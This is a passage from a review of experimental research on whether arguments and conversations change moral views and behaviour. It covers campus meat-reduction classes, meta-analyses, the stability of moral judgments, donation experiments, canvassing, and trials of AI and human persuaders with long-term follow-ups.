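In the second experiment, 102 students at another British university watched the renewable energy film, the environmental video or a video from the same makers about the ethics of animal farming. As a reward, they received a free ticket to a formal dinner and chose an omnivorous or a plant-based meal in advance. About 20% of those who had seen either farming video chose the plant-based meal, and nobody who had seen the renewable energy film did. Neither farming video had a statistically significant effect on its own, though the environmental one showed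 the stronger trend. There is no clear evidence that the ethics video, which is the closest of these materials to the Riverside class, changed what students ordered.

Hankins and colleagues suggest that students may have been warier of a fully vegan meal at a formal dinner than of a meatless sandwich at a café. They recommend that future studies track diets for longer, since a person who orders a vegan dinner one day can easily eat meat the next.

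### Changed intentions without a changed diet

Other researchers have changed what people say about meat without detecting a change in what they eat. In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a film that gave health, environmental and animal-welfare reasons for eating less meat and other animal products. They ran three randomized experiments with 217 to 574 participants each. In the first, they waited 12 days before asking participants what they had eaten, and designed the study to reduce the temptation to give a virtuous answer.

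The film raised people's intentions to eat less meat but did not detectably change their reported diets, so measuring only intentions would have made it look effective. The effect on intentions appeared when the researchers questioned viewers immediately and did not disguise the study's purpose, the conditions most likely to produce a demand effect. Some viewers may also have sincerely planned to eat less meat and then not done it.

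The failure to detect a change in diet is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. In the third experiment, the estimated effect was a fall of 1.7 ounces of meat a week, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.8 ounces to a rise of 5.4. For someone who eats five pounds a week, a fall of 8.8 ounces is 11%, more than the 9% fall at Occidental. The documentary could therefore have worked about as well as the talk without the researchers detecting it. The same is true of the Rachels essay in the experiment by Feltz and colleagues.

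Most of the pooled evidence on appeals about animals also consists of self-reports and stated intentions. In *Reducing meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (2020), Mathur, Robinson and colleagues published a plan for combining studies of these appeals in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical average of many results. Their 2021 results, the pooled evidence closest in subject to Rachels's essay, showed that the appeals reduced meat consumption, purchases or intentions, at least in the short term. But if many participants answered as the documentary's viewers did, the average will overstate the appeals' effect.

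### What stricter trials show on average

In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) tried to avoid this problem by pooling only randomized trials that measured consumption itself. The trials had to aim at reducing meat or animal products in general, so a campaign to replace beef with chicken did not count. Each needed at least 25 people per group or, when researchers assigned whole groups such as classes, at least ten groups. The Occidental trial just qualifies. The Edinburgh experiment was too small and came out after the December 2023 cutoff.

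Thirty-five papers met the rules. They tested 112 interventions on about 87,000 people. Some interventions gave people arguments or information, and others changed menus or told people what other diners prefer. The average standardized effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25, but people in those trials may have eaten more chicken and fish instead.

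The result depends heavily on which studies are included. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, an online summary of the work, reports that adding 22 studies that narrowly missed the criteria raised the average effect from 0.07 to 0.20. The researchers conclude that less rigorous studies tend to find larger effects, and that earlier reviews that included more of them may have been too optimistic.

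The average does not estimate how long the effect lasts, because it combines the Occidental records with short follow-ups. A trial could qualify by measuring consumption just one day after the intervention began.

Two experts criticized the meta-analysis in reviews for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. One of them, Matthew Jané, objected that when a paper reported a result as nonsignificant without giving its size, Green and colleagues entered an effect of 0.01 as if it were a measured value. He also objected that they took only one outcome from each study. The reviewers wanted a search that others could repeat, a formal assessment of each trial's risk of bias, and more attention to participants who drop out.

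The lead researcher defended these choices in Green (2025), *Author's response to Unjournal evaluations*. He argued that the relevant literature runs to tens of thousands of papers and that a keyword search would have been laborious and turned up little. His team instead started from earlier reviews, which supplied 73% of the 985 papers they screened. He considered strict inclusion rules a good way to guard against bias and invited critics to reanalyze the public data.

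Green's defense of the search is reasonable, but it does not address the objection about missing results. Filling those gaps with 0.01 probably makes the confidence interval too narrow, and it lowers the average if the unreported effects were closer to 0.07. Still, correcting this would be unlikely to make the very small average large. The jump to 0.20 is a bigger reason for caution, because it came from reasonable-sounding decisions about which studies to include.

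### How both results can be right

When measured on the same scale as the average effect, the campus effects are also small, and closer to the average than they look. Here, the standardized effect is the fall in meat eating divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when people choose meat with probability *p*. At Occidental, *p* was about 0.62 and the standard deviation about 0.485, so the 5.6-point fall is a standardized effect of about 0.12. The average of 0.07 would be a fall of about 3.4 points. The 6.6-point fall in the first Riverside trial is a standardized effect of about 0.13. Comparing students' overall diets instead of single meals would give larger standardized effects, because a student's average over hundreds of meals varies less than her choice at any one of them.

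Most trials could not have reliably detected effects of this size. With 25 people in each group and one measurement per person, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.07 with the same probability would take about 3,200 people in each group. So it is unsurprising that 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant, and Green notes that many of them could reflect small, real effects. The Occidental researchers had only ten classes, but they had data on hundreds of meals per student, so they could measure each student's diet much more precisely.

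The average also includes much weaker interventions than a class. Three of the Occidental researchers, working with Haile, tested animal-advocacy pamphlets on college students and found no significant long-term effect on their meals overall. Jalil and colleagues suspect that people engage less deeply with a pamphlet than with a presentation or discussion. That seems plausible, since students in a classroom have set aside 50 minutes, while a pamphlet is easy to throw away.

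The campus estimates may also be somewhat too high, since small trials that detect an effect tend to overestimate it. The Occidental dining halls were also a favorable setting, because students who wanted to eat less meat could always find another main course at the same price.

Researchers can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the problem is "unsolved." One reader of the online summary objected that an intervention with a small effect can be worth funding if it is cheap. Jalil and colleagues estimated that their talk cost about $14 per metric ton of emissions avoided. Green replied to the reader that many of the interventions probably work, but a change of a few percentage points is not transformative. He said he would probably recommend the Occidental talk immediately if it could be scaled up, though he would want at least a few other schools to check the effect.

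## Laboratory studies of moral belief revision and of answers given without argument

Researchers can more easily repeat a moral question to the same person in a laboratory or an online survey than in a classroom. Some have done this without offering any argument in between, to find out how much people's answers vary anyway.

### How often people change their answers without an argument

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it," with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognize.

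About half the ratings (49%) changed, by two points on average. In 14% of cases the participant crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. In another 11% the participant moved onto the midpoint or off it. The reversals were spread across many participants. Of the 288, 54% reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, but only about 5% did so on more than two.

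The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that psychologists often accept as adequate for a questionnaire. A correlation can therefore be close to adequate even though one answer in seven has flipped. Answers to dilemmas about killing one person to save five do not seem unusually unstable. Earlier researchers found correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 for questionnaires made up of general moral statements, and Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and found similar stability.

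Some participants may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for a reason. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 participants a third time, after another six to eight days. A reasoned change should usually last, but participants who had reversed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again, with an odds ratio of about 5. Only 16% said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Some of the remaining reversals may have been careless clicks, which the researchers could not separate from real wavering.

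Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order. In one repeated pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the operation.

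The 52 participants in the larger of two experiments split almost evenly on this pair, with 53% of choices going to the first patient. Individuals also departed from their own usual choice 14% of the time. This figure was between 10% and 14% for all the pairs that clearly divided participants in either experiment, and 1% or less when nearly everyone preferred the same patient. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair consistently.

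These percentages understate how often two answers differ. Someone who picks one patient eight times out of ten departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time. Converting the larger experiment's results in this way, and allowing for differences between participants, gives a disagreement rate of roughly 20% on the controversial pairs, somewhat higher than the 14% for the dilemmas.

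On the pair described above, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds), so haste does not seem to explain the wavering. They wavered most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. A person who thinks two patients have equally good claims can choose differently on different days without changing her principles.

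Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version in which 404 people completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Some of this change may have been gradual. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart matched slightly less closely. Some participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or been getting tired. The choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which is a problem for developers who train AI systems on such answers.

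### How wavering can look like persuasion

Suppose Dana picks Patient A over Patient B on eight days out of ten. She picks A one Monday, then reads an argument for B that doesn't change her view. The next Monday happens to be one of the days when she picks B. A researcher who has only these two answers will conclude that the argument changed her mind.

The same mistake can affect a whole experiment. Suppose 100 people lean toward A as Dana does, and another 100 lean equally strongly toward B. In the first session, about 80 of the first group and 20 of the second choose A. The researcher gives these 100 people an argument for B and asks them again a week later. The table shows the average result if the argument has no effect.

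| People who first chose A | Number | Choose B a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Lean toward A | 80 | 16 |
| Lean toward B | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 32 |

The argument persuaded nobody, but it seems to have persuaded 32% of its readers. The researcher gave it only to people who had chosen A, so every change of answer is in the direction she hoped for.

A comparison group corrects the error. If the researcher randomly picks another 100 people who first chose A and gives them nothing to read, about 32 will switch too. If 42 of the readers switch, the argument accounts for about ten percentage points, not 42.

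Averages over everyone are more reliable than counts of people who changed. Among all 200 people in the example, about 100 choose A each time, because the switches in the two directions cancel out. The 14-point difference in opinion at Riverside is a difference between group averages, so ordinary wavering is unlikely to have produced it.

Wavering can also make a lasting change look as if it has worn off. A reader who has come to favor B will still pick A on some days, so a single answer of A does not show that her view has changed back.

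### One counterexample against a principle

Most people agree that when lives are at stake, one should do whatever it takes to save as many as possible. Most also think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and give his organs to five dying patients, a case known as Transplant. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether judging this case would make people less sure of the principle.

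They recruited 195 people online and gave them six short stories to judge. The last story was Transplant for some participants and a story with no moral content for the others. Everyone then rated the principle on an unnumbered slider, which made it hard to repeat an answer later from memory. Participants had to notice the conflict between the case and the principle without being told about it.

The Transplant group agreed less with the principle. The standardized effect was 0.79 right after the stories and 0.59 about six hours later, when 67 of the participants returned to rate the principle again. The Transplant group's two ratings did not differ significantly, so Horne and colleagues conclude that the revision persisted.

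The later effect is very uncertain, however, because the groups were so small. A rough 95% interval calculated from the group sizes runs from 0.1 to 1.1, so the effect could have faded almost completely or not at all. About two-thirds of the participants did not come back, although their first ratings did not differ detectably from those of the people who did.

Horne and colleagues argue that a demand effect or a passing emotion would have disappeared by the evening. This is plausible for an emotion but less convincing for a demand effect, since a participant who wants to seem consistent in the morning may still want to in the evening. To address this, the researchers hid the principle among unrelated statements and, in a second experiment, asked participants about it only after a delay, so they had no earlier rating to match. They report that the revision lasted several hours.

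The choice of case probably made revision more likely. Of the six dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used, Transplant produced the fewest reversals, at 8%. Horne's participants were therefore weighing a firm judgment about a case against a principle that they may never have examined, and they revised the principle. Rachels asks for a harder revision in his essay. He starts from a principle about suffering and asks readers to give up the judgment that it is fine to eat chicken, which most of them act on every day.

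### Arguments and reasons

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave participants a story much like Haidt's opening example, about a brother and sister who sleep together, and either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong. Some participants could answer immediately, while others had to spend time thinking first. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had that extra time. This looked like good evidence against Haidt's view that private reasoning rarely overcomes an intuition.

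The result has not held up well. Herec and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, with considerably larger samples and analyses registered in advance. Participants had either no time to reflect or two minutes. In the first repeat, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a detectable difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, but extra time did not increase its advantage. The researchers conclude that the original pattern either does not exist or depends on the setting or the kind of people tested.

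In another experiment in the 2012 paper, Paxton and colleagues found that people gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas (answers that favor the greatest overall benefit) after solving math puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat findings from the paper. In at least one of them, the puzzles did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

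The failed replications do not show that arguments cannot change moral views, because people's judgments about the incest story are hard to change with any argument. Opinions about factory farming may be easier to change, particularly among students who have never thought much about it.

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, used a wider range of dilemmas. Participants chose between two options and then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. When they chose again, people who had read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who had read only supporting ones, but the differences were small. Most people kept their first answer whatever they had read. They also rated the reasons for their own side as better.

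Reasons rarely changed people's answers within a session, yet 14% of answers reversed over a week with no reasons given. People who have just made a choice can remember it, and they may not want to contradict themselves a few minutes later. After a week, many will have forgotten what they said. The number of people who switch therefore depends on the delay as well as on the argument. Stanley and colleagues avoided confusing the two by comparing groups that answered after the same short interval.

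In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tried changing the question people asked themselves. They used the *veil of ignorance*, an idea that philosophers and economists had applied to the design of whole societies. A person behind the veil has to decide what she wants without knowing which of the people affected she will be. If one person's death would save five, for instance, she has a five-in-six chance of being among those saved.

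In seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total, people who did this exercise before answering an ordinary version of the same dilemma gave more utilitarian answers than people who had not done it. The researchers found the same pattern in a medical dilemma, a question about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity. The ordinary question came shortly after the exercise, so these results do not show whether people would still give the revised answer the next day.

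Horne's participants became less utilitarian after thinking about a case, while Huang's became more utilitarian after imagining themselves in everyone's position. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a more recent study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules, but not to consequences. The revised view depends on what people are led to think about, and thinking harder does not seem to push views in any one direction.

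### A semester of philosophy

Most of these experiments on revision lasted a single session, and the longest delay in any of them was six hours. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) questioned 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students who were not taking it, at the start and end of a semester. Their main analysis covered 12 controversies from the course, including abortion, the death penalty and eating meat.

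The researchers did not expect the course to push students toward the same side on every issue, so they measured how far each answer moved in either direction. Any wavering counts as change on this measure, so only the difference from the comparison group is informative. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' answers moved 0.26 points more per issue than the other students' answers (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.38). Philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue.

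The course ran out of time for two planned topics, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, and the researchers saw no change in students' views on either. This suggests that the teaching mattered, and not just a semester at college. But students chose whether to take philosophy, and those who did may have been more willing to change their minds. Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups in their initial views or their answers to questionnaires about thinking style, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

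Students who said they relied less on intuition by the end of the course tended to change their views more. Those who said they deliberated more became more confident but did not change their views more. Oktar and colleagues suggest that philosophy changes minds mainly by giving people reasons to distrust their intuitions. This fits neither Kohlberg's account nor Haidt's very well, since arguments made a difference by weakening intuitions. The evidence is only a weak correlation between students' descriptions of their own thinking and their changes of view.

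The course presented arguments on both sides of each issue, unlike the reading at Riverside. But students answered the second questionnaire at the end of the course, while the material was still fresh. The results show that views can change over months of teaching, but they don't show whether the changes last once the teaching stops.

### What people see first

People's answers can also depend on the order in which they consider cases, which psychologists call an *order effect*. A person may approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five if she considers that case first. She may be less willing to approve if she has just condemned pushing a man in front of the trolley to stop it.

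Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) considered professional philosophers a "best case" population for resisting the effects of the order in which moral cases are presented, because of their training. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. The philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as the other groups' did. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

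In 2015 the same two researchers reported a follow-up in which some participants had to pause and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it.

These results complicate the counterexample experiment, because in both studies people rated a principle differently depending on what they had just read. But Horne's Transplant group had a reason to answer differently, since they had considered a relevant case that the comparison group had not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had all seen the same cases before they rated the principles, so the order of the cases must have made the difference.

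An order effect is hard to detect in any one person, because she normally meets the cases in a single order. Comparing groups that saw different orders gives only a minimum for how many people are affected. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other approve of an action, presumably at least a tenth of people would have answered differently in the other order, but the share could be much larger if some people shift in each direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make a similar point about framing effects in general, which are differences caused by how a question is presented. They therefore tested four kinds of framing by showing the same people different versions. Some of the changes in such a design may be ordinary wavering, since some participants would have changed their answers even if they had seen the same version twice.

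## Donation experiments and persuasion trials with later follow-up

In most of the laboratory studies, participants lost nothing by giving any particular answer. Donation experiments measure behavior, because participants have to give up money, or at least a chance of it, to donate. But researchers usually record the decision within minutes of presenting the argument. Political scientists who study persuasion have more often followed up weeks or months later, though mostly to ask for opinions.

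### Arguments for giving money away

Many of the arguments used in donation experiments come from a 1972 article by Peter Singer. He wrote that anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He argued that people who can cheaply save children in distant countries have the same duty to them.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested a version of this argument in an experiment with 975 American adults. Their version added that people favor nearby victims because of evolution, and that this gives no reason to think distance matters morally. Some participants read the argument, some saw an emotional appeal with a photograph of one child in need, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone had a chance of winning $100 and decided beforehand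 how much of it they would give to a highly rated charity working on global poverty.

| What participants read | People | Average donation | Difference from no appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 196 | $35.66 | |
| Argument | 197 | $41.83 | +$6.17 |
| Emotional appeal | 200 | $45.51 | +$9.85 |
| Argument, then emotional appeal | 187 | $47.40 | +$11.74 |
| Emotional appeal, then argument | 195 | $43.94 | +$8.28 |

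The argument passed the researchers' statistical tests, which looked only for an increase in donations. A conventional 95% interval, calculated from their standard errors, runs from a fall of about 30 cents to a rise of nearly $13, so the evidence that the argument increased donations is only moderate. The researchers found no significant difference between the argument and the emotional appeal, but the sample was too small to show that the two work equally well. The emotional appeal could have raised anywhere from $3 less to $10 more than the argument. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the increase may have come from a reminder that poor children exist rather than from the argument's reasoning.

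After deciding how much to give, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 among those who had read the argument and 3.28 among those who had read nothing, a negligible difference. As with the receipts at Riverside, the argument seems to have changed what people did more than it changed their stated opinion, although it was supposed to change behavior by changing opinion.

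### Stories against arguments

Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) used a stricter comparison. Their control group read a passage from a middle-school physics textbook, which took about as long to read as the other texts. The rest of their 918 online participants read a Singer-style argument, a true story, or both. The story was about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl in India whose family had to work in a sand mine until a charity helped free them. Participants then learned that one in ten would receive an extra $10, and chose how much of it they would give to one of six charities.

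In the preliminary data, the average donation was $3.97 after the physics passage, $4.17 after the argument, $4.70 after the story and $5.04 after both. People who had read the story also expressed more favorable opinions about giving, by about two points on a scale from 5 to 35. The argument alone had no clear effect on opinions or donations, so in this experiment the two changed together.

The story and the argument differ in content as well as form. The story describes a family's rescue from slavery, while the argument is about poverty in general and concludes that readers are doing wrong if they keep their money. One of the blog's readers pointed out that the story has an unusually emotional subject. A dry argument against slavery might have done better than the one about poverty, and a story about a malaria net might have done worse than Mamtha's.

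The argument's failure is also less clear than it looks. The 95% interval for its effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons, ran from donations 55 cents lower than with the physics passage to 97 cents higher. Donations vary so much from person to person that an experiment with 250 people in each group has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true increase of 50 cents. Several such experiments on an argument that works slightly would probably give mixed results.

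*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports mixed results from four experiments, one with hypothetical money and three with real money. Participants who read a story gave about $1 more on average than the control groups, and so did participants who read certain arguments. In a blog post about the paper, *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), Schwitzgebel describes the effects of arguments as considerably weaker on average than those of stories and not always detectable. He adds in the comments that he was surprised the arguments worked in the fourth experiment.

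### A contest for the best argument

By 2019, Schwitzgebel was wondering whether he and his colleagues were simply bad at writing persuasive arguments. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half for the winner and half for a charity they chose, for an argument that raised more in donations than a physics passage did. Entries had to be fairly dry, without stories or named individuals. Schwitzgebel's *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) describes the result.

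About 100 people entered. The organizers chose 20 arguments and tested them on about 2,500 people, then retested the five that had raised the most on new participants, with about 335 for each argument and 471 for the physics passage. The retest matters because some of the top five had probably ranked that high partly by chance, which would not carry over to new participants. All five still raised more than the physics passage. Out of a possible $10, the average donation was $2.58 after the passage and between $3.32 and $3.98 after the arguments.

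Singer and Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They explain that $25 can prevent a child from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight. They say most people would pay $25,000 or more if they could. They conclude that it is good to give, because the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child. The entry's lead over the other four finalists could have been due to chance.

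Participants also rated how convincing they had found the text and said whether it had made them give more. Only the trachoma argument scored higher than the physics passage on these questions. Readers of the other four arguments gave 74 cents to $1.28 more than the control group but were no more likely to say they had been persuaded. Asking people whether a physics passage convinced them is odd, so this comparison may be poor, but the result fits the ratings of moral responsibility in Lindauer's experiment.

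The first study in the preprint *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Brodie, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, involved five arguments and 2,161 people. It appears to be the final round of the contest, so it should not count as a second success. The second study looked at what the successful arguments had in common, with 8,982 people each reading one of 90 arguments. Arguments raised more when they mentioned children, described the specific results of a donation or stressed that a small sum does a lot of good. Answering counterarguments and saying that all people matter equally were less useful.

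This pattern suggests that the donors may not have revised a moral view. Singer's argument has a moral premise, that people matter equally, and a factual one, that effective help is cheap. Someone who already thought it good to save a child's sight may have given more because she had just learned that it costs $25. However, the features were not randomly assigned to arguments, and an author who mentions children may also write better in other ways.

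The factual explanation also has a problem. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) reports three experiments in which some people read the measured results of a program that gives cash to the poor. Those people gave more than a control group, but a version with impressive results raised about as much as one with barely positive results. Readers seem to have responded to the presence of numbers without taking in what the numbers meant. A Singer-style argument also raised more than the control text, and a recipient's own story raised the most.

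All these donations cost participants little. In the experiments with a one-in-ten chance of $10, promising an extra dollar cost the participant ten cents on average, out of money she had not expected to have. Each participant decided once, straight after reading, and nobody had another chance to give a few months later. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020), rational appeals may be especially promising for long-term changes in behavior, but Lindauer and colleagues leave this to further research.

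### A second chance to donate

A British trial did offer people that second chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, with 18 professional canvassers whose company had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. The AI and the canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate to that charity in text conversations of about ten minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical. Afterward, all 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

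People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so the conversation resembled the first paragraph of the trachoma argument more than the second. The experiment is evidence about persuading people to do a good deed, and only indirectly about moral argument.

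About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice, but could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. The difference between the AI and the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it remained.

It is harder to tell whether a small part of the AI's own effect lasted, because the control group started with only 341 people. Even on the first day, the 21.3 pence effect had a margin of error of almost five pence either way. If a seventh of the effect had lasted, the remaining three pence would have been too small to detect. Donors may also have felt in September that they had done their share in the spring, which would hide a lasting change in their view of the charity.

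### Canvassers and deliberators

The best-known evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), for which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to the homes of 501 voters in Miami. The canvassers talked with half of the voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They talked with the other half about recycling. The voters then answered online surveys that the researchers presented as unrelated to the visit, which makes it less likely that voters gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

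Voters who had talked about transgender people felt about ten points warmer toward them on a 100-point scale. The difference had not faded when the surveys ended three months later. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, and remained so after the researchers showed them opposing arguments.

Attitudes toward a minority and its legal protection are closer to morality than most of what persuasion researchers study, but the canvassers did not rely mainly on argument. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three further experiments with 6,869 voters, one of which separated argument from the rest of the conversation. Arguments alone for including unauthorized immigrants had no detectable effect, but when canvassers also swapped personal stories with voters, without judging them, the conversations had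 a small effect (*d* = 0.08) that lasted at least four months. Lasting change therefore depended on stories, which also raised the most money in most of the donation experiments.

*America in One Room* exposed people to much more argument, from both sides. Over a long weekend in 2019, researchers led by James Fishkin at Stanford brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss immigration, health care and three other issues in small groups, using balanced briefing papers. By the end, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on many policies, compared with a control group that stayed at home.

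The researchers questioned both groups again about a year later. Their follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, mainly reports that participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted in 2020. Because the ballot is secret, the only evidence of whom they chose is what they told the researchers. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater engagement with politics. Someone can follow politics more closely for a year and still return to her old opinion on immigration, so the voting result does not show how much of the initial change in opinion lasted.

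### Conversations with AI

The early evidence on persuasion by AI concerned factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that discussed something else with the AI. The effect was just as large two months later.

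Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues asked British adults to discuss political issues with GPT-4o for about nine minutes. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

The 2026 trial had a longer follow-up. Before they studied donations, Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and champion debaters. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from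 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

At follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' remained. Both figures are rough. The 95% interval for the AI's remaining effect implies a share between 3% and 26%, and the humans' share could also be as high as 26%. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months. This is a good reason to take the surviving 1.9 points seriously. It does not show that the other 11 points were real changes of view that later wore off, since some of them may have been politeness toward a partner who had just spent a quarter of an hour making a case. (The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, which matters for how much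 trust a revised view deserves.)

The follow-up evidence on AI persuasion does not yet cover moral questions either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI changed people's moral stance, but the earlier follow-ups of AI conversations that they mention, at one and two months, were about politics and conspiracy theories. A follow-up experiment on moral views would be fairly easy to run, since an AI could present Rachels's or Singer's argument to thousands of people at little cost and question them again the following year, alongside people who had discussed something else.

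### A workshop that changed opinions but not donations

Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026), in *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, measured opinions and donations, and whether the effects lasted, in one trial. They studied a compulsory three-hour workshop on climate change at ten French universities, in which students calculate their own carbon footprints and play a game about cutting emissions. The researchers could not excuse anyone from the workshop, so they randomly assigned each of 167 groups to answer a questionnaire either just before or just after it.

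Support for three policies was about seven points higher among the 902 students who answered after the workshop than among the 943 who answered before it. The policies were a tax that would double the price of beef, a ban on short flights and an all-vegetarian university canteen. Students could also enter a lottery for €100 and promise part of the prize to a climate charity. Those who had just taken the workshop promised €2.55 less on average than the others, who promised €32. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the workshop made students more generous.

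A student can consistently support a beef tax without giving to a climate charity, or give without supporting the tax. Bradley and colleagues found that the workshop worked mainly by convincing students that the policies would be effective. If so, few students had to revise a moral view, and the workshop gave them no particular reason to think better of the charity.

Six weeks later, 330 of the students answered another questionnaire. Support for the beef tax was 20 to 22 points above the researchers' baseline, depending on the method, about three times the effect measured on the day of the workshop. The workshop's effect is unlikely to have tripled in that time. Every student had taken the workshop by then, so there was no untreated group, and the students who replied were more left-wing and ate less red meat than those who did not. We therefore cannot use the result to estimate how much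 of the original effect lasted, and Bradley and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

### How much of the first effect was left

The table lists the trials that allow a comparison. "All" means that the researchers found no decline, though they could have missed a modest one.

| Trial | What people were asked about | Delay | Share of first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla | Transgender people | 3 months | All |
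| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
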